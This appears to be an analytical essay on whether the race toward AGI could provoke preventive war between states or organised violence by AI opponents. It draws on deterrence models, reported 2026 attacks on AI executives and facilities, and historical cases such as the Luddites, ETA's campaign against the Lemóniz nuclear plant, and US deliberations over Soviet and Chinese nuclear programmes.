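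Many of these answers rest on limits that greater intelligence would not remove. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose a route of attack, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, an ability he regards as fanciful. He adds that if we assume AGI could have any power that physics allows, countries have no reason to race for it either, because none could trust its own leaders with such powers. The rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary.

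### Whether AI could still weaken deterrence

Some models of the race begin with the outcome that Fearon considers so unlikely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a fixed cost. The strike becomes worthwhile when V is greater than

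(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If the damage D is 1,000 and I is 10, a state with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize of at least 122 to attack. Doubling D raises this to 233, so more destructive weapons discourage attack. This restraint is absent from the model of the AGI race. There, the first state to get AGI dominates its rivals so completely that they cannot retaliate, and one state's waiting does not lower the risk of global catastrophe. The severity of the catastrophe therefore does not affect any state's threshold for deploying AGI.

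That conclusion follows from the assumption that the winner would totally dominate the losers. Fearon's essay gives good reasons to want more evidence for that assumption. If the losers could still destroy the winner's cities, fear of retaliation would restrain the winner too.

The same formula also shows a weakness in Fearon's case. Raising the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the necessary prize from 122 to about 20, so AI might make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to work. Fearon replies that leaders would hardly trust an estimate of 99 per cent for an operation they could not test, and that few would see enough to gain from a planned attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

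Cyberattacks are harder to dismiss than missile strikes. The calculation with 60 launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently, but an intruder in a shared command system might disable many of them together. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly failed to achieve strategic results, chiefly because human experts are scarce. AI could remove that limit, so the past weakness of cyberattacks is no longer a good reason to assume that AI could not silence every submarine long enough to disarm a country, though this does not show that it could.

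Even successful countermeasures could be dangerous. The legal research institute LawAI expects countries to take high-risk steps to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, and several of the measures Fearon lists would be high-risk. A missile that accepts no instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but its owner cannot call it back. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident, and a country that found one might well treat it as the start of a war. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could lead to an expensive and risky arms race.

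His argument also assumes that the defender has time to adapt. A government can't build new submarines in a few months, though cheaper measures, such as decoys or stricter separation of computer networks, would take less time. Hiding a weapon is also usually easier than finding it. Deterrence would be most at risk if a state made a large advance in cyberattack or surveillance without warning and used it at once.

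Secure nuclear forces also would not protect everything a trailing state cares about. Fearon thinks the first state to use AGI well in battle might seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. He also thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If he is right, L in the inequality above is much smaller, but not zero. The mutual fear that prevents a large war may also encourage small attacks, because each side expects the other to avoid escalating.

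### Slow conversion and fast theft

Turning AI into military power would also take time. In Fearon's example, even a superb plan for drone swarms would require thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests before any army could use it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even if a military had a perfect intelligence to advise it, its opponents would still adapt, and the difficulties that make decisive victory between great powers so rare would remain. If policymakers share this view, preventive war over AGI should be unlikely.

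Burdette also helped write a RAND study of AI and future warfare that advises militaries to rely on numbers, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattack. Deception would be poor advice if AI were certain to detect it. But the study is preliminary, as the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* makes clear, and researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change fighting.

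If a rival needs five years to turn AGI into weapons, a trailing state still has an incentive to attack, because a strike might still work during that time. But the state can also use those years to catch up, and it can wait to see how good the weapons are, which is the main reason the delay favours peace. The delay favours peace less in cyber operations, where a new method of attack needs no factory and may give no visible warning.

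Espionage could also reduce the motive to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, stealing their research and then putting the technology to better use. A Chinese attack on the American laboratories would destroy the work China hoped to steal. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could make effective use of a private company's AGI.

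Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, gives this strategy some support. In 2025 he judged that the leading AI companies were far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to adapt and run the stolen models.

That limit is serious for China, because a stolen model would not give it an equal share of AI's benefits if it could run only a fraction as many copies as the leader. Spying makes the trailing state less inclined to attack, but it also gives the leader a motive for war, the fear of losing its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash considered this fear the more likely motive.

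### Kreps on the years before AGI

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the years before AGI arrives may be more dangerous than its arrival, which many accounts of the race treat as the moment of greatest danger. In this period, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that a powerful technology is coming but don't know how far their rivals have got, what those rivals intend or what they would fight over.

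Kreps builds her argument on the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that arms for defence can frighten its neighbours, who can't tell its purpose and so arm in turn. Each side may eventually conclude that it should fight before the other grows stronger. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because rivals can see so little of each other's progress.

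The same uncertainty weakens the common argument that nobody will attack to stop AGI because nobody will notice it arriving. As Stokes warned, a state that cannot see the threshold may attack too early. Delaney treats the size of America's lead as more important than any date, since China would expect disempowerment if America had superintelligence and no other country had anything similar. That lead may be as hard to measure as the threshold. Participants in the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage.

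Kreps therefore prefers a fast and fairly open race to a slow and secret one. She assumes that governments could follow progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. Once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might lead to war, and similar forecasts would help them avoid misunderstandings.

Moving faster could lower the total risk of war by shortening the uncertain period. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the total would be about 18 per cent over twenty years and 3 per cent over three. But a fast race may be more dangerous in each year that it lasts. If the annual risk in the three-year race were above about 6.5 per cent, the twenty-year race would be safer overall.

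There are good reasons to expect a higher annual risk. Burdette and Demelash count a rapid shift in power among the main causes of preventive attack, and Brundage warns that haste makes companies careless. He reports that companies sometimes allowed many months for outside testing of new models in 2023, but only days or weeks by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

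Openness would also be hard to maintain. Kreps concedes that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that did not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Her hope for shared simulations faces the information problem, since a government has no reason to trust a forecast from its rival's machine and has a strong incentive to feed false data into a shared one. She makes a better case that uncertainty is dangerous than that AGI would end it.

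In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI to be fifteen to thirty years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the AI of a developer six months behind could complete tasks only about a third as long. These are software tasks, so the figure does not show that military power will shift equally fast, but it makes a long, slow approach to AGI harder to count on.

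### A false belief is enough

All these arguments concern what AI will actually do, but governments act on what they expect it to do, which is the central point of Mueller's essay. The state in the earlier example valued a missile strike at 25 and put its drawbacks at 40, so it held back. Even if Fearon is right about submarines, its leaders could wrongly come to believe that AI would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, and they might double L from 100 to 200. The strike would then seem to be worth 50, and they would attack over an advantage that was never going to exist.

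According to Clark, governments need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but the more firmly their leaders believe in its power, the more likely they are to consider an attack.

The sceptics' best answer is that a false belief about AI would not be enough by itself to start a war. A rival that may be invulnerable in five years can still retaliate today, so leaders would also have to believe that it would not escalate if they struck its data centres. For decades, nuclear weapons have made leaders cautious about assuming this. They could more easily believe it about a cyberattack or sabotage if the victim could not prove who was responsible. A false belief about AI therefore seems much more likely to cause a covert attack than an open war, although a covert attack could lead to open war.

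Evidence about what leaders believe is mixed. LawAI writes that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, but supports this with the views of Dario Amodei, who is a company executive rather than a national leader. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Fearon's essay singles out this possibility, which it takes from a paper Mitre co-wrote, as too unlikely to justify pre-emptive attacks. Senators who heard only the warning might see the danger very differently. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security* and found them deeply uncertain, with incompatible ideas of what AI would do.

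Public statements in late 2026 do not settle whether leaders expect AI to cancel nuclear deterrence. President Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests that he thinks AI is important to national power, not that he expects it to have this effect. His administration's use of the word "superintelligence" is also a poor guide to official beliefs, because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported. A Chinese analyst who took the phrase literally could badly misread what the US government thought it was building. Stokes's findings about Beijing are also mixed.

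Advisers in Washington have responded to the uncertainty by recommending flexibility. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, partly by making its AI industry harder to cripple. Another RAND paper, summarised in Clark's *Import AI 473*, recommends spending money now to keep options open because the path to superintelligence is so unclear. A government that followed this advice would have less reason to risk everything on one forecast.

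Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to have doubts about superintelligence. Those doubts make an attack years in advance less likely, but they would do little to prevent one in a month when intelligence agencies on both sides were reporting a breakthrough and neither side could tell how large it was.

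## Whether opposition to AI is turning into organised violence

De Garis expected opponents of AI to turn to sabotage and assassination long before they had an army. In 2026 people attacked the homes of an AI executive and a city councillor, smashed up two AI offices in Montreal and cut power lines in Europe. None of these attacks killed an AI developer or an official. They show that some opponents will use violence, but a war would require people who can keep fighting after police arrest the first attackers.

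### Attacks on executives and officials

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outer gate on fire. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He was allegedly carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, called for their killing and asked others to join him.

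The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, with a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

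*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, though two days after the attack a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him.

Early on 12 April someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm and seized three guns. The Next Web (2026) called the shooting the second security incident at the property in three days, but OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that it had nothing to do with Altman. Without other evidence of a motive, the shooting should not count as an attack on AI.

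In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI, *Wired* reported. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

The other shooting of April 2026 clearly had a target. On 6 April a gunman fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his son, who was at home, were unhurt. CBS News reported that police had no suspect and that the FBI was helping them, and no arrest has been announced since. Gibson kept supporting the project. Opposition to data centres was already strong across the county, but this was the first time it had turned violent, according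 to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

### Sabotage and an alleged armed plot

Groups carried out most of the attacks on property. In mid-September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and vandalised an AI company's building nearby. One message read "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

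Some European groups have more experience with sabotage. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes Vulkangruppe, a group that sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and burned power cables in Berlin in early 2026, leaving thousands of people without electricity. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France and cut power to arms factories. A few days earlier, police in Rome had detained a man on suspicion of planning attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three Americans between 1978 and 1995. The man allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

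The closest thing to an armed organisation is a group charged in an American case that was only partly about AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026) describes an alleged plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House on 14 June. It alleges that the men gathered firearms, explosives and drones, trained together, and sorted recruits into tiers by how much they would risk. Their alleged targets included the president, the vice-president, Israel's prime minister and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. The charges, not yet proved in court, carry sentences of up to life imprisonment.

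The National (2026) reported that the Justice Department had named opposition to AI data centres as one of the motives, but the department's announcement of the indictment does not mention data centres. The case is better evidence that armed extremists can add AI to their grievances than that opponents of AI are forming armed groups.

Nobody knows how quickly such violence is growing, and a few heavily covered cases in one year cannot establish a trend. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees a quiet escalation over the past fifteen years but says there is no comprehensive global database of attacks. Researchers have often categorised even the Unabomber under environmentalism.

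### Fear of extinction and anger over land, power and jobs

Moreno-Gama is the only one of these suspects whose alleged motive closely matches that of de Garis's Terrans. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, quote court documents in which he wrote of "our impending extinction". The note at Gibson's house was about data centres. The Montreal graffiti gives no reason for wanting to burn data centres, and Mila is an odd target for anyone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning of it.

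Anti-technology extremists often object to far more than AI. Lubrano describes a belief that all technology forms one "mega-machine" in which people are only cogs. AI is a prominent target because it seems to threaten people's livelihoods, their sense of what it means to be human, and their survival. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* finds no single ideology behind past anti-technology violence in the United States.

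Most opponents have more ordinary complaints. They worry about electricity bills, noise, water, farmland and work, and they resent having had no say. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, points out that people near a data centre live with its drawbacks while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Some local officials signed agreements that prevented them from naming the developer or saying how much power the project would use, so residents suspected a secret deal. Water may be a smaller problem than many opponents think, because newer centres often recycle it, but correcting that belief would not remove their distrust.

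These differences affect how the conflict could end. A developer can pay for a new substation, move to an old factory site or leave. A worker who has lost a job might accept retraining or a share of the profits. But lower electricity bills would do nothing to address the fear of someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Many deals are therefore possible with the larger group of opponents, but those with the most extreme fear have the least to bargain over.

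The two groups can still help each other. Gradient Flow describes environmentalists, labour activists, social conservatives and AI safety campaigners uniting behind a slower build-out. A data centre also gives people who fear extinction something nearby to oppose. An April 2026 analysis in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, makes a similar point about violence. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, the analysis warns that data centres give AI a physical location, and that the councillors who approve them live much closer to angry residents than the companies' executives do.

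### The much larger peaceful opposition

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups organising against data centres in 24 American states. It estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in the following three months. Delayed projects may still be built, and projects can have other problems, so not all of this can be attributed to opponents. Wilkins cites an estimate that opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment by mid-August 2026. That figure measures investment at risk, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

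Local governments have also stopped projects. In August 2025 a developer withdrew its plan for a large data centre in St Charles, Missouri, after residents protested, and the city council then banned new ones for a year. The same month, the council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for another proposed data centre, Project Blue.

The public is also uneasy about AI, though neither of the following figures measures support for violence. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Gradient Flow puts opposition to data centres at close to 70 per cent, a figure that includes people with no project nearby, but it cites no poll.

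After the Indianapolis shooting, the neighbourhood group fighting the data centre said it would "not allow violence to define this movement", according to Mirror Indy (2026). Stop AI's decision to report its former member is stronger evidence than such a statement, because the group acted against one of its own before any attack took place. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject private attacks.

Reactions online were less restrained. Lubrano found people sympathising with the attack on Altman, including one who suggested it should happen every night. The Soufan Center, a security research group, found hundreds of threatening posts about AI, but the Counter Extremism Project notes that these made up a small fraction of the discussion. Approval from strangers might encourage another lone attacker, but it would not give him money, weapons or somewhere to hide.

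### The Luddites

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had far more support in their communities. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, knitting machines that had existed for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut wages. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked newer machines that could replace them.

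War with France had damaged trade, and food was expensive. Few of the workers could vote, the law banned trade unions, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed old laws that protected the woollen trades. Nottinghamshire knitters nevertheless petitioned Parliament to regulate their industry. The House of Commons passed a weakened bill in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The workers often wanted better terms from an employer, and breaking his machines put pressure on him when they could not legally organise a strike. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages.

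The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Owners armed themselves too. On 11 April 1812 a mill owner, William Cartwright, and a handful of soldiers and workers fought off an attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, fatally wounding two Luddites. Seventeen days later, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities in York hanged seventeen men the following January.

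Repression broke up the Luddite groups, and cheaper food and better trade from 1813 relieved some of the hardship that had produced them. The attacks flared up again in the slump of 1816. The Luddites had secrecy, local sympathy and thousands of potential recruits, but they could not hold territory or defeat the army. They never became one national force, because knitters in Nottingham and cloth finishers in Huddersfield had different employers and different demands.

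### ETA and the Lemóniz nuclear plant

ETA, the armed group that fought for Basque independence from Spain, ran the most successful violent campaign against a large technological project. The electricity company Iberduero began building a nuclear plant at Lemóniz, near Bilbao, in the early 1970s, when Spain was under Franco's dictatorship and residents had little chance to object. Peaceful opposition grew quickly after Franco died in 1975, and well over 100,000 people marched against the plant in Bilbao in 1977.

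ETA attacked a guard post at the site that December. Its bombs killed two workers in 1978 and a third in 1979. In January 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the company demolish the plant within a week, and then murdered him. Huge crowds of Basques protested against the killing, but in May 1982 ETA murdered Ryan's successor, Ángel Pascual, and work stopped. The Spanish government froze the project in 1984 and abandoned it a decade later.

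ETA helped to stop Lemóniz by making engineers afraid to work there. But the 1984 freeze also covered reactors elsewhere that ETA had not attacked. Spain had ordered more nuclear plants than it needed, and its electricity companies were deep in debt. The government compensated the owners through a charge on customers' bills that lasted until 2015. Mass opposition and poor economics also contributed to stopping Lemóniz, so the case does not show that violence alone would have stopped it.

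The anti-nuclear movement did not create ETA, which already had weapons, money from extortion, hiding places across the French border and supporters who wanted an independent state when it took up this popular cause. ETA killed five people in its campaign against Lemóniz, out of more than 800 in the whole conflict, and it continued killing long after the plant was abandoned.

An armed group with other aims could adopt opposition to AI in the same way, which seems more likely to lead to organised violence than peaceful campaigners taking up arms. Vulkangruppe and the men accused of the White House plot are early, much weaker examples. But AI companies would be harder to stop than Iberduero because they can move their work between many data centres. ETA could frighten engineers away from Iberduero's one half-built plant.

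### How the companies and the authorities have responded

AI companies mostly rely on guards, cameras and the police. Altman's guards reported the gunshot on 12 April, and a camera recorded the car's number plate, which led police to the two suspects. This is ordinary protection for wealthy executives, unlike the private armies that de Garis imagined for the Cosmists.

The *CTC Sentinel* analysis warns that if executives are better protected, attackers may turn to less protected people and equipment, such as contractors, local officials and substations. Lubrano therefore recommends backup systems as well as guards, so that damage at one site cannot cause a wider breakdown. Judging by what happened at Rawfolds, if a company's guards killed a protester, the movement would gain a martyr and perhaps a reason to arm.

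There is little public evidence that AI companies secretly watch activists, but in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Some of the groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Lubrano wants companies, universities and governments to share intelligence about threats, which could prevent attacks but could also put lawful critics under surveillance. He warns that treating such critics as a security threat would strengthen the most radical voices. A useful safeguard would be to open a file on someone only when there is evidence of weapons, scouting of a target or a specific plan, because opposition to AI is too common to identify a terrorist.

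American officials have taken a hard line. The federal prosecutor in Moreno-Gama's case said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy. Wilkins reports that police have also arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings about data centres. Some of them may have broken the law, but arrests at public hearings can easily convince others that objecting there is pointless.

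Altman responded to the firebombing with a blog post asking people to tone down their rhetoric about AI. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, also argues that discussion should rest on facts instead of fear, and quotes Dario Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" approach. This is good advice for people who exaggerate, but those who sincerely think extinction is likely could only sound calmer by hiding what they believe. AI executives have themselves warned of extinction and mass unemployment, and Gradient Flow predicts that the public will be suspicious if they suddenly become more reassuring. A speaker on a panel covered by The National worried that telling people AI is inevitable can make vulnerable people desperate.

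### What opponents would need to fight a war

So far opponents of AI have shown little sign of acquiring what a war would require.

| Requirement | Situation in 2026 | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting organisation | Lone suspects and small groups, mostly with different aims | One group claims attacks in several places and carries on after arrests |
| Money and weapons | Fire, vandalism and small arms; a larger arsenal alleged in the White House plot | Regular fundraising or extortion, weapons stores and training aimed at AI |
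| Territory or refuge | No known area under opponents' control | Residents or local officials hide attackers, and police stay away |
| State backing | No known government arming them | A government supplies arms, training or a safe base |
| Support from the wider movement | Prominent groups and writers reject violence | Large groups excuse attacks or form armed wings |

Refuge and state backing matter most, because they could turn a few cells into a force that survives for years. A country losing the AI race might have a motive to provide them. It could slow the leading country by secretly helping saboteurs there, and blame local protesters if anyone found out. According to Gradient Flow, foreign attempts to stir up opposition online may have taken place but attracted almost no interest. Sending explosives would be far more serious, and the victim might reasonably see it as an attack by the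 government that sent them.

Even without these changes, a rise in attacks would be dangerous. Lone attackers could kill several executives or black out a city, though this would be terrorism or sabotage rather than an armed conflict by UCDP's criteria.

### Votes, moratoria and compensation

Opponents of data centres can vote out councillors, challenge permits in court, ask for a moratorium or bargain with the developer, options that the Luddites lacked. Gradient Flow finds that their bargaining position has improved as communities that welcome data centres have become scarce. Two years earlier, companies were asking towns for tax breaks, but some officials now think they could refuse and demand larger benefits.

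Those benefits can be substantial. Gradient Flow expected Microsoft to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of about 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. A large project may also employ about 500 construction workers for two to six years, though far fewer people work there afterwards. But if residents already think a company has bought their council, they may see a larger payment as a larger bribe. Compensation works better when people can also refuse the project.

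Local governments sometimes reject a data centre but cannot stop it. Gradient Flow describes a township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for one. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to fight a much richer company. After Tucson refused Project Blue, the developer continued with its plans outside the city limits. Defeats like these could persuade opponents that peaceful methods do not work. The Counter Extremism Project therefore recommends open approval procedures, published figures for power and water use, and a real right of appeal.

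Abrams (2026) notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents vocally opposed the data centre, but only one turned to violence. Public hearings did not stop the gunman, and they are unlikely to stop someone in a mental health crisis. They are more likely to reduce the number of neighbours who would shelter an attacker or fund an armed group, which makes them more useful against organised violence than against lone attackers.

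Local victories are worth much less to people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer can build in another state or country, perhaps with weaker oversight. These opponents need national laws and international agreements, and they may lose several votes before they win one. Their patience will depend on how much time they think is left. Suppose an opponent thinks a ban has a one-in-five chance of winning at each national election. If five elections remain before superintelligence arrives, the chance of at least one victory is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, but if only one remains, it is 20 per cent. Faster progress in AI could therefore make peaceful politics look less worthwhile to the most frightened opponents, even if their support among voters stayed the same. A temporary limit on the most powerful systems would give them more chances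 to persuade the public before the decision became irreversible.

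## What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that might let one state dominate another. Since 1941, many governments have had to decide whether to let an enemy acquire them. They have attacked an enemy's nuclear programme a few times, mostly when the enemy had no nuclear weapons. More often they considered an attack and decided against it.

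### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American leaders expected a rival they feared to catch up. In that situation, a commitment problem should tempt the leading state to attack.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In a letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he recalled that after the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, he had urged the countries that favoured such control to threaten war unless it let inspectors in. He did not expect Soviet leaders to yield without a war, and he thought one would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe for centuries. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that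 Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. But threatening war while expecting the other side to refuse is close to advocating it. Russell seems to have agreed by 1959, when he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, according to The Spectator (1996).

Professional strategists had advised Russell to wait because they thought that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months later, so the strategists' advice favoured peace partly because they misjudged how long the monopoly would last.

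Some American officers also wanted to be able to attack first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini that urged the United States to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, drew President Truman's attention to that passage, but preventive war never became policy. In 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly recommended preventive war.

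The monopoly also had limited military value. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) told the Joint Chiefs that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people. Gentile relates that the group expected the attacks to destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and perhaps to make the survivors more willing to fight.

In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, rejected preventive war for similar reasons. It argued that atomic bombing would not force the Kremlin to surrender, that Soviet troops could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and that a long war would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect. The review also warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that foreign anger would make it hard to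 build a peaceful order afterwards. It did allow a pre-emptive attack if a Soviet attack was under way or about to begin.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study on a Pentagon website, names moral aversion to starting a war as the most important reason for American restraint. Truman's memoirs support this view, saying "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile thinks Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into a period when planners thought mainly about winning a war. The moral and military reasons both favoured restraint, so the case cannot show which would have prevailed if they had conflicted. The United States was the only owner of a revolutionary weapon for four years and still did not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

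### The decision not to attack China

China looked like an easier target than the Soviet Union because it was much weaker and President Kennedy thought it had only a couple of nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his officials did more than talk about destroying them. According to one adviser, Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to bomb the sites.

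In June 1961 Kennedy raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. By late 1963 American officials were considering whether to drop saboteurs from Taiwan into China, and the Joint Chiefs had completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested looking into a nuclear strike instead.

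Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did most to weaken the case for an attack. In a 1963 study he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America, so China's leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. In April 1964 he examined the possible attacks and found four main problems:

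- American intelligence might not have found all the targets.
- Success would gain only about four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack on China if China was openly violating a worldwide arms control agreement. His view supports the claim that a treaty banning superintelligence would make force easier to justify. But he expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate an arms control agreement of that kind.

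On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided it would be better to let China test its bomb than to attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, and of approaching Moscow again. Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was running for election on a peace platform, but Burr and Richelson cannot say how much that influenced him.

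American intelligence had also misunderstood the programme. In late August, CIA analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they expected it to use plutonium and thought it did not have enough. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant that had been producing suitable material since January, though the analysts believed it was behind schedule. A sabotage raid on the suspected plutonium site at Baotou, one of the options Robert Johnson considered, would have left the uranium plant untouched.

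### Other attacks that governments considered

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes many other cases in which a government seriously considered an attack.

| Possible attacker and target | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Israel | 1967 | Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site, Dimona, during the crisis of that year |
| Soviet Union and China | 1969 | Soviet leaders considered strikes during a border crisis, when China already had nuclear weapons |
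| Soviet Union and South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked Washington to help with an attack, and Washington did not agree |
| India and Pakistan | 1982 to 1987 | Indira Gandhi approved a strike on an enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute |
| United States and North Korea | 1994 | American officials were ready to risk war, but the two countries made a deal |

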